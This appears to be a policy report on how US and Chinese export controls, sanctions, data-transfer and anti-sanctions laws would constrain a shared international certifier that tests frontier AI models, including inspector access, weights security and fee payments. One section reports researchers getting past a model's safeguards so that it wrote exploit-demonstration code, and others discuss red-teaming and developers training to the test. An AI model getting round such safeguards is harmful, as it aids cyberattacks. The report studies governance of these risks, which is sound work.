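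The rule requires publication of the AI safety standard but not of the models tested against it, so keeping a model secret does not disqualify the test. Charging for copies of the standard would not disqualify it either, as long as any interested member of the public could buy one.

In reply to a commenter, Commerce confirmed that the exemption could cover a certification authority that did not belong to the organisation behind the standard. Another commenter described private events where rival companies test unreleased products against each other and exchange only the technical details needed to make them work together. Commerce said it agreed with most of the comments in that group. Testing an unreleased model for compliance with a published standard therefore fits the exemption's wording reasonably well. The extension to compulsory standards also helps, because a regulator might require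 a certificate before a model is released.

The main limit is that people may release an item without a licence only if it is EAR99, is on the control list only for anti-terrorism reasons, or concerns certain uses of cryptography. In 2022 Commerce asked whether this range was wide enough for fields such as AI, but in 2024 it kept the range unchanged. Anything more sensitive, such as technology for making advanced chips, still needs a licence, even if the certifier asks to see it for a published standard.

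If weights are now EAR99, a literal reading of the rule would let an American developer give a frontier model's weights to a Chinese inspector as part of a certification without the export regulations applying to the release. Commerce almost certainly did not intend this, since it justified the rule as a limited release of "low-level technology and software". It could close the gap by giving weights a new entry on the control list. A developer that relied on the literal reading without first asking Commerce would be taking a large risk to get a certificate.

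A good safety test may also have to stay secret. If the standard required a model to pass a confidential set of questions about biological weapons, Commerce might say that an essential part of the standard was unpublished. The certifier could reduce this risk by publishing the abilities it tests for, the scoring method and the pass mark, and withholding only the questions. Open-ended attempts to break a model's safeguards would be harder to defend, because nobody can publish in advance what the tester will ask.

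### A Chinese inspector at an American developer

Suppose the example certifier sends a Chinese citizen without a US green card from its Geneva office to a developer in San Francisco. She will spend two weeks testing an unreleased model and checking whether the developer protects its weights from theft.

The developer would have to go through her programme item by item:

| What she receives | Is it a release to China? | What the developer needs |
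|---|---|---|
| The published standard and public papers about the model | No | Nothing |
| The model's answers to her prompts | Probably not, under Commerce's long-held position | No licence unless Commerce has imposed one by letter |
| A detailed plan for protecting the weights | Yes, if it contains technology under the regulations | A classification of each part, and a licence for any part that is restricted for China |
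| Design details of the developer's own AI chips | Yes | Almost certainly a licence |
| The weights | Probably | No licence under a weights entry, but Commerce's advice in writing |

The security plan would probably take the most work. Much of it would cover ordinary management, such as who holds the keys to a server room, but a thorough plan also describes encryption, specialised software and the machines that run the model. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule keeps licence requirements for China on technology related to advanced chips. The developer should either get a licence or remove the chip details from her copy. If the details are removed, the certifier would have to decide whether it can judge the security without them.

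The inspector's employer matters as well as her nationality. If she were on secondment from a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List, the developer might be releasing technology to that laboratory. The certifier could ask inspectors to cut ties with companies and state laboratories while they work for it, but that would make it harder to recruit people who know the Chinese industry.

She will also want to take her notes back to Geneva. If they contain controlled technology, carrying them out of the US is an export to Switzerland, and showing them to colleagues may count as an export to each colleague's country. The licence for her visit should also cover her report and its readers. Otherwise, she may not be allowed to tell her own organisation what she found.

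Sending a Swiss inspector would avoid many of these problems, because the developer could then look up the export rules for Switzerland rather than China. But Chinese developers provide $30 million of the certifier's income. They and their government might reasonably object if American firms could have inspectors from anywhere except China.

### An American inspector at Zhipu

Suppose an American employee of the certifier flies from Geneva to Beijing to test a model at Zhipu, which is on the Entity List. Her laptop holds an American-made program that sends the model thousands of prompts and scores the answers.

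If the program is publicly available as open-source software, the regulations do not apply to it and she needs no licence. If it is not public, taking it from Switzerland to China is a reexport. A simple program for asking questions and scoring answers would probably be EAR99. One that also contained working tools for breaking into computers might have its own entry on the control list.

Whether she needs a licence depends partly on where she runs the program. If she installs it on Zhipu's computers, she gives a listed company a copy, and the Entity List would normally require a licence even for EAR99 software. Most of the usual exceptions are unavailable for listed companies. If she keeps it on her own laptop and connects to the model through its normal interface, she has a better argument that Zhipu receives only prompts. She would still need to make sure that nobody copied the program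 from her laptop.

The standards rule could remove the need for a licence even if she installs the program. The program would have to be EAR99 software or otherwise within the permitted range, and she would have to release it to Zhipu for the purpose of applying a published standard. Before September 2022, the exemption covered only Huawei and its affiliates, so it would not have applied to Zhipu.

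Conversation is riskier because the exemption covers only what the inspector says for the purpose of the standard. Suppose Zhipu's model fails for giving useful instructions for an attack on a power grid. She can explain which requirement it failed and how the certifier measured the failure. If a Zhipu engineer then asks how American developers prevent the same problem, and she describes an unpublished method she saw in San Francisco, she may be releasing American technology to a company on the Entity List. The certifier would need written rules on what its inspectors can say, and it could have a colleague sit in on technical meetings.

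GAO notes that US export law can restrict certain high-risk activities by Americans, as well as the movement of goods and information. An American tester could therefore face restrictions if her work supported Chinese military intelligence, even if she carried no American goods or information. Ordinary safety testing is very different from such work, but the certifier should find out who will use the model before assigning her.

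Moving the visit to one of Zhipu's unlisted subsidiaries would avoid the Entity List's restrictions only while the Bureau of Industry and Security keeps its rule on affiliates suspended.

If the certifier tested the model in a rented data centre outside China, the computing might count towards a threshold in the November 2026 rule. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips for a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power "to or for" companies based in China, and it is not clear whether a certifier's tests would be "for" Zhipu. Testing one model might use little computing power, but the operator would still have to consider the centre's other Chinese customers and might turn the certifier away.

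### Reducing the exposure

The certifier could avoid most of these difficulties by seeing less, but its certificates would then prove less.

Testing only through queries creates the least exposure to export controls. The certifier's staff could sit in Geneva, send prompts to a model in San Francisco or Beijing, and record the answers. But they could not examine the model's internal workings, retrain it to see whether its safeguards conceal dangerous abilities, or check whether its weights are well protected. They also could not easily tell whether the model they were querying was the one the developer planned to release. A certificate based on queries could therefore honestly cover little more than the model's observed behaviour on the test dates.

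Inspectors could get closer access to a model by working on the developer's premises, using the developer's computers. The weights would stay in the building instead of going to Geneva, which lowers the risk of theft. Releasing technology to an inspector from China would still be a deemed export to China, even in San Francisco. The developer would also control the equipment, so it could give inspectors too little time or computing power, and they might have no way to repeat a test later. The certifier could require a digital fingerprint of the weights and compare it with one taken from the released model, but it would still need someone it trusts to take the second fingerprint.

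Publishing the test methods would help the American inspector in Beijing most. Public software falls outside the export regulations, so she could leave a copy with Zhipu. Other laboratories could also rerun the tests and catch the certifier's mistakes. But a developer that knows all the questions can train its model to answer them correctly without making the model safer, and publishing a complete set of tests for whether a model helps with biological weapons could itself be dangerous. The certifier could publish its testing program and sample questions while keeping the live questions secret. This would make its certificates harder to get by cheating, but outsiders could check less of its work.

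The certifier could separate the work most fully by using national teams. American inspectors would examine American models, Chinese inspectors would examine Chinese ones, and both teams would send their results to Geneva. Each team could get deep access without releasing technology to the other country, as long as its reports gave scores and conclusions but left out the technical details behind them.

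The US government has already used a national arrangement for chips, in a January 2026 rule that requires an independent laboratory to test advanced chips in the United States before they are exported to China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, no company based in China or Macau may control the laboratory, which must also meet conflict-of-interest conditions. This is only a partial precedent, because the laboratory checks a product for the US government, whereas the certifier would have to convince two governments that distrust each other.

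The drawback of national teams is that each country has to trust the other's inspectors. American customers might put little trust in a certificate for a Zhipu model if no foreigner had been given access to the weights, and Chinese customers might have the same doubt about an American model. If each developer's fees went to the team that tested its models, the example certifier would spend American developers' $60 million on the American team and Chinese developers' $30 million on the Chinese one, so the companies would be funding two national inspectorates that shared a standard and a logo.

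A mixed arrangement would keep more of the benefit. National teams could inspect the weights and security on the developer's premises, while a multinational team tested every model through queries, using the same published method and secret questions. The multinational team could compare its results with the national team's report and ask about any discrepancy. It still could not confirm the security findings itself, so the certificate should list separately what each team examined and what access it had.

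## Checking what Chinese law allows

A Chinese developer that wants a certificate has to send money and information about its model out of the country. China lets companies pay for foreign services but requires banks and tax offices to check that the services are real. Its rules on sending information abroad are stricter, and officials were rewriting them for AI in late 2026. China also has laws against obeying foreign sanctions, so if the US Treasury blocked a Chinese developer, the certifier might break American law by serving it and Chinese law by refusing.

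### Getting the fee out of China

DeepSeek's $10 million fee would be a payment for services. Under China's foreign-exchange regulations the state does not restrict such payments, so DeepSeek would need no quota or special approval to buy the dollars. It would still have to document the purchase:

1. DeepSeek signs a contract with the certifier that sets out the tests, the price and the payment dates.
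2. It files the contract with its local tax office. The tax and foreign-exchange authorities require this for any single service payment above $50,000, under their joint Announcement No. 40 of 2013. Since a 2021 amendment, one filing before the first payment covers later payments under the same contract.
3. It takes the contract, the invoice and the tax filing to its bank. Above the same $50,000, the bank must check that the documents match the payment. Below it, the bank normally need not ask for them unless the purpose is unclear.
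4. The bank converts the yuan and sends the money.

The fee is 200 times the threshold, so the full checks apply. Splitting it into small payments would look like evasion. Large Chinese technology companies routinely do the paperwork for these checks, but a bank might ask more questions than usual about a new foreign organisation that nobody in China has paid before.

The filing also helps the tax office collect any tax due. China charges 6 per cent value-added tax on most business services, which would add $600,000 to a $10 million fee. The contract should specify who pays it. China would normally tax the certifier's profit only if its staff did some of the work in China.

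A testing fee would be the simplest form of payment. For a donation, the bank would normally want a notarised agreement stating what the money was for. If DeepSeek took shares in the certifier, it would have to file the overseas investment with the planning and commerce authorities. Private companies do not generally need permission to join a foreign association, though a state-owned company would usually want its supervisors' consent.

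The certifier may itself need permission to work in China. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-security centre, explains in its briefing *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026) that certification bodies there must get approval from the national certification regulator. Testing from Geneva might not count as certifying in China, but sending inspectors to Beijing probably would. A foreign non-profit must also register an office or find a Chinese partner to file its temporary activities, and it is not allowed to do profit-making work in China. A non-profit certifier would therefore need officials to agree that charging for an inspection was not profit-making.

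### What information can leave

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers goods, technology and services with both civilian and military ("dual-use") applications. It applies when a Chinese company or citizen gives a controlled item to a foreigner, even inside China, much like the American rule on deemed exports. Officials can also require a licence for an unlisted item that may endanger national security, which could include a detailed record of how a model breaks into computer networks.

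China controls sensitive technology that is not dual-use through a separate catalogue. Announcement No. 28 of 2025 confirms that dual-use technology falls under export control instead. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, contains one list of technologies that may not leave China and a much longer list of restricted technologies. Restricted technology needs an export licence. Technology outside the catalogue can leave freely once the exporter registers the contract, according to the commerce ministry's July 2025 explanation.

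On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the science ministry published a draft revision that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that the revision would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. It would also restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

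How far the draft would restrict the certifier depends largely on whether it needs its own copy of the model. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* explains that the draft would not control access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to state television as saying that this holds even for services that run on a controlled model. Staff in Geneva could therefore send prompts to a restricted model in Hangzhou. But MOFCOM lists running a model locally overseas as an example of what it can restrict, so copying an unreleased 2-trillion-parameter model onto the certifier's own computers would probably need a licence. The certifier could freely use weights that the developer had already published, because the draft excludes technology in the public domain.

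Testing by prompts, the least revealing method, is thus the one that Chinese and American export rules both come closest to leaving alone.

If a Swiss inspector reads a security plan at the developer's premises in Hangzhou, the catalogue may not apply until she takes her notes home, because it covers transfers from China to other countries. But showing her the plan could already be an export under the Export Control Law if the plan contains dual-use technology.

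China licenses exports of restricted technology in two stages. Officials have up to 30 working days to decide whether the exporter may negotiate, then up to 15 more to examine the signed contract. The total of about nine weeks is a long wait for a developer with a model nearly ready for release. Under the draft, MOFCOM would ease licensing, in some cases through automatic licences, for joint research using overseas resources and for work on international standards. Certification may not qualify as standards work, because it applies a standard rather than setting one. The US Commerce Department's own exemption explicitly covers both setting standards and certifying against them, and a Chinese developer would want MOFCOM to say the same before relying on the Chinese provision.

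Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, but one duty took effect when MOFCOM published the draft. Until the final catalogue comes into force, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies, including licences to use them abroad and transfers already under way. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered by 22 October, only six days after publication, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global*. Those registrations covered open releases and overseas licences, and officials might take longer over a closed model that a developer wanted to show to foreign inspectors.

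Officials may also want tighter limits than the draft contains. Reuters reported in July that they had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The certifier would want to test those unreleased models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) mentions that report alongside MOFCOM's assurance that most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

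Individual engineers also have reason to be careful. Since 15 September 2026, State Council Decree 841 has allowed officials to stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country for breaking the rules on exports or technology transfers in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (CMS, *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*). A Zhipu engineer who risked an exit ban by answering an inspector too fully would probably say as little as possible.

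### Whether the certifier is a foreign enforcement body

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval. Fines can reach 5 million yuan in serious cases. A certifier that can only issue or refuse a certificate is probably not such a body, because it cannot prosecute or punish anyone.

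The certifier's legal position could change once governments used its work to enforce their own laws. If a European regulator could order the certifier to hand over Zhipu's test records, Chinese officials might argue that Zhipu had given them to the regulator through an intermediary. They would have room to argue this because the law does not define a law-enforcement body. The certifier could promise in its contracts never to pass on raw data, but regulators would have to trust certificates they could not check. A treaty would provide a stronger legal basis, because Article 36 directs Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties that China has joined.

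Other data rules apply no matter who receives the information. A company needs a security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad. Under rules from March 2024, most companies also need one before sending abroad personal information about more than 1 million people in a year, or sensitive personal information about more than 10,000. A certifier should rarely need either kind of data. It could ask the developer to remove users' details from incident logs and to let inspectors look at samples of training data in China.

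Questions about suppliers could cause more trouble. In the spring of 2026 the State Council issued Decree 834, on supply-chain security. RegFollower, a regulatory news site, expects two of the decree's articles to affect firms that investigate supply chains in China, and notes that enforcement agencies have broad discretion over what counts as a violation. CMS's *China increases pressure by ramping up sanctions and anti-sanctions toolkit* reports that MOFCOM followed in June with measures for its own supply-chain security investigations. An inspector might ask where Zhipu got its chips as a routine security question, but Chinese officials could see it as help in enforcing American chip controls.

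### If US law forbids the fee and Chinese law protects it

China has passed several overlapping laws against foreign sanctions since 2021:

- MOFCOM's blocking rules of January 2021 deal with foreign laws that improperly stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with companies in third countries, as Paul Hastings' *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains. MOFCOM can order people not to comply with such a law.
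- The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 forbids anyone to carry out foreign restrictions that discriminate against Chinese citizens or organisations, and lets the victims sue. It also lets the government freeze a listed person's property in China and ban Chinese dealings with them. Implementing rules issued in March 2025 give officials more detailed powers, including penalties for foreign companies that ignore these bans.
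- State Council Decree 835 of April 2026 deals with foreign laws that reach improperly beyond their own territory. It mostly organises and strengthens existing tools, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Once officials identify and announce an improper foreign measure, nobody may carry it out or help to do so.

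China's blocking rules protect third-country business such as a fee paid by DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, to a certifier in Geneva. If the US Treasury put DeepSeek on the SDN List halfway through a year DeepSeek had paid for, the certifier would probably stop testing its models, since the certifier's American staff could not continue and its bank would object. DeepSeek could then sue in a Chinese court to make the certifier resume testing and pay compensation.

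DeepSeek may need the government's help to do this. According to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*, Decree 835 allows a lawsuit only over a measure that officials have identified. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* allows a lawsuit over "improper extraterritorial measures" without stating that condition. If Reed Smith is right, officials could prevent a suit under the decree by not publicly identifying the measure, although DeepSeek might still try to sue under the older Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

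DeepSeek could claim much more than a refund. The unused half of its fee would be $5 million, but if it also lost $20 million of foreign contracts that required a certificate, the claim would be $25 million, a quarter of the certifier's annual budget. A Chinese judgment would be hard to collect if all the certifier's property were in Switzerland, because Swiss courts could refuse to enforce it. But a Chinese court could try to seize money that Zhipu and Alibaba still owed the certifier.

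Decree 835 created a Malicious Entity List for foreigners who promote or take part in improper foreign measures. Officials can forbid Chinese companies to deal with anyone on the list or give them data. If they did this to the certifier, it would lose all its Chinese customers and the whole $30 million from China, which would do more damage than one lawsuit.

Chinese officials can also extend these measures to any organisation that a listed party controls or helped to set up or run. A certifier with no shareholders would avoid the American 50 percent rule, but that would not protect it from the Chinese measures. If an American developer sat on the certifier's board and Beijing later listed that developer, officials could restrict the certifier as well.

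The decree lets a Chinese citizen or organisation ask for permission to comply with a foreign measure. The certifier's Chinese employees or a Chinese subsidiary could apply, but the provision does not mention foreign organisations.

On income alone, the certifier would usually do better to obey Washington. If it dropped DeepSeek, it would have $90 million a year, or $70 million if Beijing then barred all Chinese companies from paying. If it kept DeepSeek, it would have $100 million, but only $40 million if the Treasury blocked it and the American developers left. If the certifier expected no Chinese retaliation, keeping DeepSeek would give it a higher expected income only if the chance of being blocked by the Treasury was below one in six. If it was certain of retaliation, that chance would still have to be below one in two. Chinese developers can make the same calculation before they join,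 and may conclude that their certificates depend on the US Treasury.

China has used these powers sparingly. MOFCOM issued its first blocking order on 2 May 2026, more than five years after it made the 2021 rules. The order protects five Chinese companies that the United States had placed on its SDN List over Iranian oil, and bars Chinese citizens and organisations from recognising, enforcing or complying with the sanctions. The order is based partly on those rules, and Reed Smith do not list the new decree among its legal grounds. *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese trade-law site CTILS, presents the decree itself as restrained.

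A similar order for DeepSeek would bind the Chinese bank sending its fee and probably the certifier's Chinese employees, but would not directly bind the certifier in Geneva. MOFCOM might act faster for DeepSeek than it did for the oil companies, some of which had been under sanctions since 2025, because DeepSeek is far better known and leaving it unprotected would be embarrassing.

### China's measures against US companies in summer 2026

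China retaliated two weeks after the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and others to the 1260H list, which mainly restricts US defence contracting. On 22 June the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) put ten American companies on its export control list, and the finance ministry told government buyers not to purchase products made by 46 others. MOFCOM said China was responding to the Pentagon's list.

The ten include the drone makers Red Cat and Teal Drones and two rare-earth producers, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Nobody in any country may supply them with dual-use items that originate in China unless MOFCOM makes an exception. According to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies*, the 46 are defence contractors and their affiliates, including Shield AI, which makes military AI, and parts of Lockheed Martin and Boeing. The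 purchasing ban does not cover American-owned companies operating in China.

Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* calls the measures largely symbolic. Most of the 46 companies could sell little to the Chinese government anyway, because the United States has embargoed arms sales to China since 1989. Arnold & Porter also think China wanted to avoid escalation, since it did not respond to the listing of its consumer technology companies by naming their American counterparts.

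China's next round of sanctions, on 5 August, targeted testers and auditors. It came after the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had restricted Chinese equipment and laboratories and the Department of Homeland Security had banned imports from more Chinese companies over forced labour. According to CISTEC's translation of the official orders, MOFCOM used the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law to ban organisations and individuals in China from any dealings with Compliance Testing, an Arizona laboratory that it accused of helping the FCC. It imposed the same ban on six other American organisations for supporting the forced-labour measures. One of them was the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry coalition that audits its members' suppliers.

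On the same day, China's certification regulator suspended factory inspections that Chinese certifiers had been contracting out to certification bodies in the United States. According to CISTEC, US factories might find it harder to get Chinese certificates as a result, which could delay some American goods bound for China.

| Measure | American parties named | What China restricted | Could a named party pay the same certifier as Alibaba? |
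|---|---|---|---|
| Export control list, 22 June | 10 defence, drone and rare-earth companies | Supplying them with Chinese dual-use items | Yes, but the certifier could not pass them such items |
| Purchasing ban, 22 June | 46 defence contractors and affiliates | Government purchases of their products | Yes |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law orders, 5 August | A test laboratory and six other organisations | All dealings with organisations and individuals in China | Probably, under a separate contract |
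| Inspection suspension, 5 August | None by name | Contracting follow-up factory inspections out to US certification bodies | Not applicable |

Teal Drones could therefore share a certifier with Chinese developers, although the certifier could not give it a controlled testing program written in Shanghai. An American developer under an August-style order would face more restrictions. It could pay its own certification fee, but a Chinese company could not sign a funding agreement with it, and an inspector living in China could not test its model. A Chinese inspector living in Geneva could probably test it, because the orders apply to people within China.

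According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Dueling lists*, both governments like using lists because this lets them apply pressure without a wider break in relations. MOFCOM called its August measures restrained but promised more if the United States imposed new restrictions.

MOFCOM punished the seven organisations for helping American agencies, and it could accuse an independent certifier of the same thing. Suppose the certifier refused a certificate to a Zhipu model that gave useful help with cyberattacks, and the US Commerce Department cited its findings when blacklisting another Chinese developer that used the model. MOFCOM could then treat the certifier as it treated the laboratory in Arizona. The certifier could refuse to write private reports for any government and instead publish its results to everyone at once, but it could not stop American officials from quoting them.

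## Judging how governments use their power over companies' payments

US and Chinese laws allow officials to act far more often than they require them to. Officials can therefore make a lawful fee unlawful overnight, without a vote by any legislature. They can also ask a company privately not to pay, in which case its lawyers have no rule to check. Or they can push companies to pay by making a certificate a condition of selling a model.

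Both governments intervened in AI companies' affairs in 2026. Those cases give some idea of how quickly each government acts, whom it acts against and what makes it wait.

### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Three days later, the company received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to suspend access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

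Anthropic now needed an individual licence before it exported either model or released it to a foreigner. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times (2026), and Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

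Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets Commerce tell a single company it needs a licence because its product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security notes that Commerce has sent private letters about chip exports to China fairly regularly, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

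Few people had to approve the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export controls, told a House committee in July that it had gone through no interagency review and needed none (S&P Global, 2026). House members had already asked Commerce in a letter how it could bypass the interagency and public-notice process that the emerging-technology provision describes (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

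The reason given in the letter also differed from the event that prompted it. Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, and did not mention cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so other laboratories could repeat the comparison.

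Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew all the controls on 30 June. Lutnick publicly cited an evaluation of the remaining diversion risk (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). His letter to Anthropic recorded the company's promises to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*). *Check Before Launch*, Sexton's (2026) memo for the think tank Third Way, therefore goes too far when it says the administration did not explain its decision or say what had made the model safe. Anthropic also described a new filter that stops the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but the government has not published its evaluation,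 so outsiders cannot tell whether the filter or the promises counted for more.

An American developer under such an order could still pay the example certifier but could not let its foreign staff in Geneva even query the model. If every American developer were under the same order for 18 days, the certifier would lose access worth about $3 million of the $60 million those developers pay it each year. The certifier could survive that loss, but it could not promise developers that certification would prevent such an order. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. According to Sexton, the officials who received the Amazon report had taken no part in those evaluations.

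### Requests, and payments that governments can compel

The administration also got some of what it wanted by asking. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners after a request, with no published order. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted when officials asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily, a request reported by Politico and cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

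These requests became public because they affected products that millions of people were waiting for. A request to skip a payment to the certifier in Geneva would be much harder to notice, because the developer might just tell the certifier that its priorities had changed.

The US government can also use its purchasing to pressure companies. In March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two sides failed to agree on limits to the military use of the company's models. A developer that sells to the government would have this in mind if an official said he disliked the certifier.

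Governments can also use the same powers to bring in money. After the Fable order, Anthropic offered the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work beside government testers and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. These commitments resemble an in-kind fee. Anthropic presents them as partly a continuation of earlier work, so the order did not produce all of them, but the government had weakened the company's bargaining position by switching off its best model.

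Congress could make such payments routine. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would have the government license private auditors called Independent Verification Organizations, and developers would pay them. According to Sexton, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

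The example certifier might want such a licence because it would give American developers a legal reason to hire it. But because of the reporting duty, Beijing would see the certifier as an arm of the American government. In August, China punished a testing laboratory for much looser cooperation with an American regulator. The licence could make the certifier's $60 million from American developers more secure but cost it the $30 million from Chinese ones.

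A simpler method is for governments to require the shared certifier's certificate for public contracts or for sale in their countries. If the US and China both did so, developers would pay without much persuasion. But either government could later accept a domestic certificate instead, and the certifier might then lose all its American or all its Chinese customers in the same year, rather than one at a time as it probably would under a purely voluntary system.

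### Listings that Washington withdrew or held back

On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and the router maker TP-Link to the 1260H list, then withdrew the new version minutes later without explanation. At the time, Trump expected to visit China in April, and analysts told Bloomberg that reposting the list before the trip would be a show of strength (Bloomberg, *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military*, 2026). The Pentagon reissued the list on 8 June, after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May.

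The Pentagon had evidently decided in February that Alibaba belonged on the list. The four-month delay that followed and the summit held during it suggest that diplomacy played a part, though no official has confirmed this. The Pentagon may instead have spent that time correcting a mistake in the document.

The evidence on DeepSeek is more direct. Stan (2026) notes in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that committee approval normally leads to a listing. But Commerce published none of the listings approved in 2025 for DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Kessler had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions. By June 2026, Commerce had gone longer without adding to the list than at any time in more than a decade.

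Commerce's delay extended beyond doubtful or commercially sensitive cases. Some of the companies had supplied Russian drones that were recovered in Poland, and dozens had sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, according to Reuters' sources. The state-run Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) quoted experts who called the delay a positive signal for relations with Washington. The delay helps a certifier hoping to collect from DeepSeek this year, but Commerce has the listing ready if relations worsen.

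The US Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November. The best known is Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that the government had been investigating since 2024 over possible smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Commerce will by default refuse licences to supply the seven, but it cited only a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any had happened, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

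Before the listing, members of Congress asked why Commerce had not acted against Megaspeed, and one senator proposed a bill that would have forced a decision within 30 days. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Lutnick for the delay, while Trump defended Lutnick as careful not to upset China.

None of the seven is known for training frontier models, and no report since June shows Commerce listing DeepSeek. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as an Alibaba subsidiary, but other accounts of the listing do not mention the connection. Either way, Alibaba could still pay its fee.

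### Beijing's reversal of the Manus purchase

Meta bought Manus, the maker of an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research, in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Earlier that year, Manus's parent, Butterfly Effect, which once had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, had tried to leave China by laying off its staff there and reincorporating in Singapore. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the move also helped it get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI.

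Chinese officials opened an investigation soon after the announcement of Meta's $2bn deal with Manus. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Meta said the deal fully complied with the law. In the spring of 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered Meta to undo the deal on national security grounds.

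By then Meta had owned Manus for months and connected it to its own systems. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June Meta put up a barrier between the two companies' data and told staff to stop using Manus. Manus's founders were then trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. A week later, *Meta faces $2 billion buyback as China orders reversal* (Mullick, 2026) reported that Manus's original investors planned to pay $2 billion.

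Manus announced on 11 August that it would operate independently again. According to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), it would also delete the data that some users had generated since the day Meta took over. Even the state-owned China Daily, in *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), called this a rare reversal of a high-profile technology deal.

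The Manus case shows that registering in Singapore may not put a Chinese-founded company beyond Beijing's reach, and that Beijing will undo a deal after the money has been paid. A Chinese developer therefore could not rely on a foreign subsidiary to protect its fee. If Beijing ordered DeepSeek to recover a $10 million annual fee seven and a half months after paying it (the time between Meta's purchase and Manus's announcement), the certifier would already have spent about $6 million on tests.

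The comparison is limited because Meta was buying a whole company, including its engineers and technology, whereas a certifier would examine a model for a few weeks without taking it away. Beijing would find a testing fee much easier to tolerate, at least as long as the inspectors left with little technical information.

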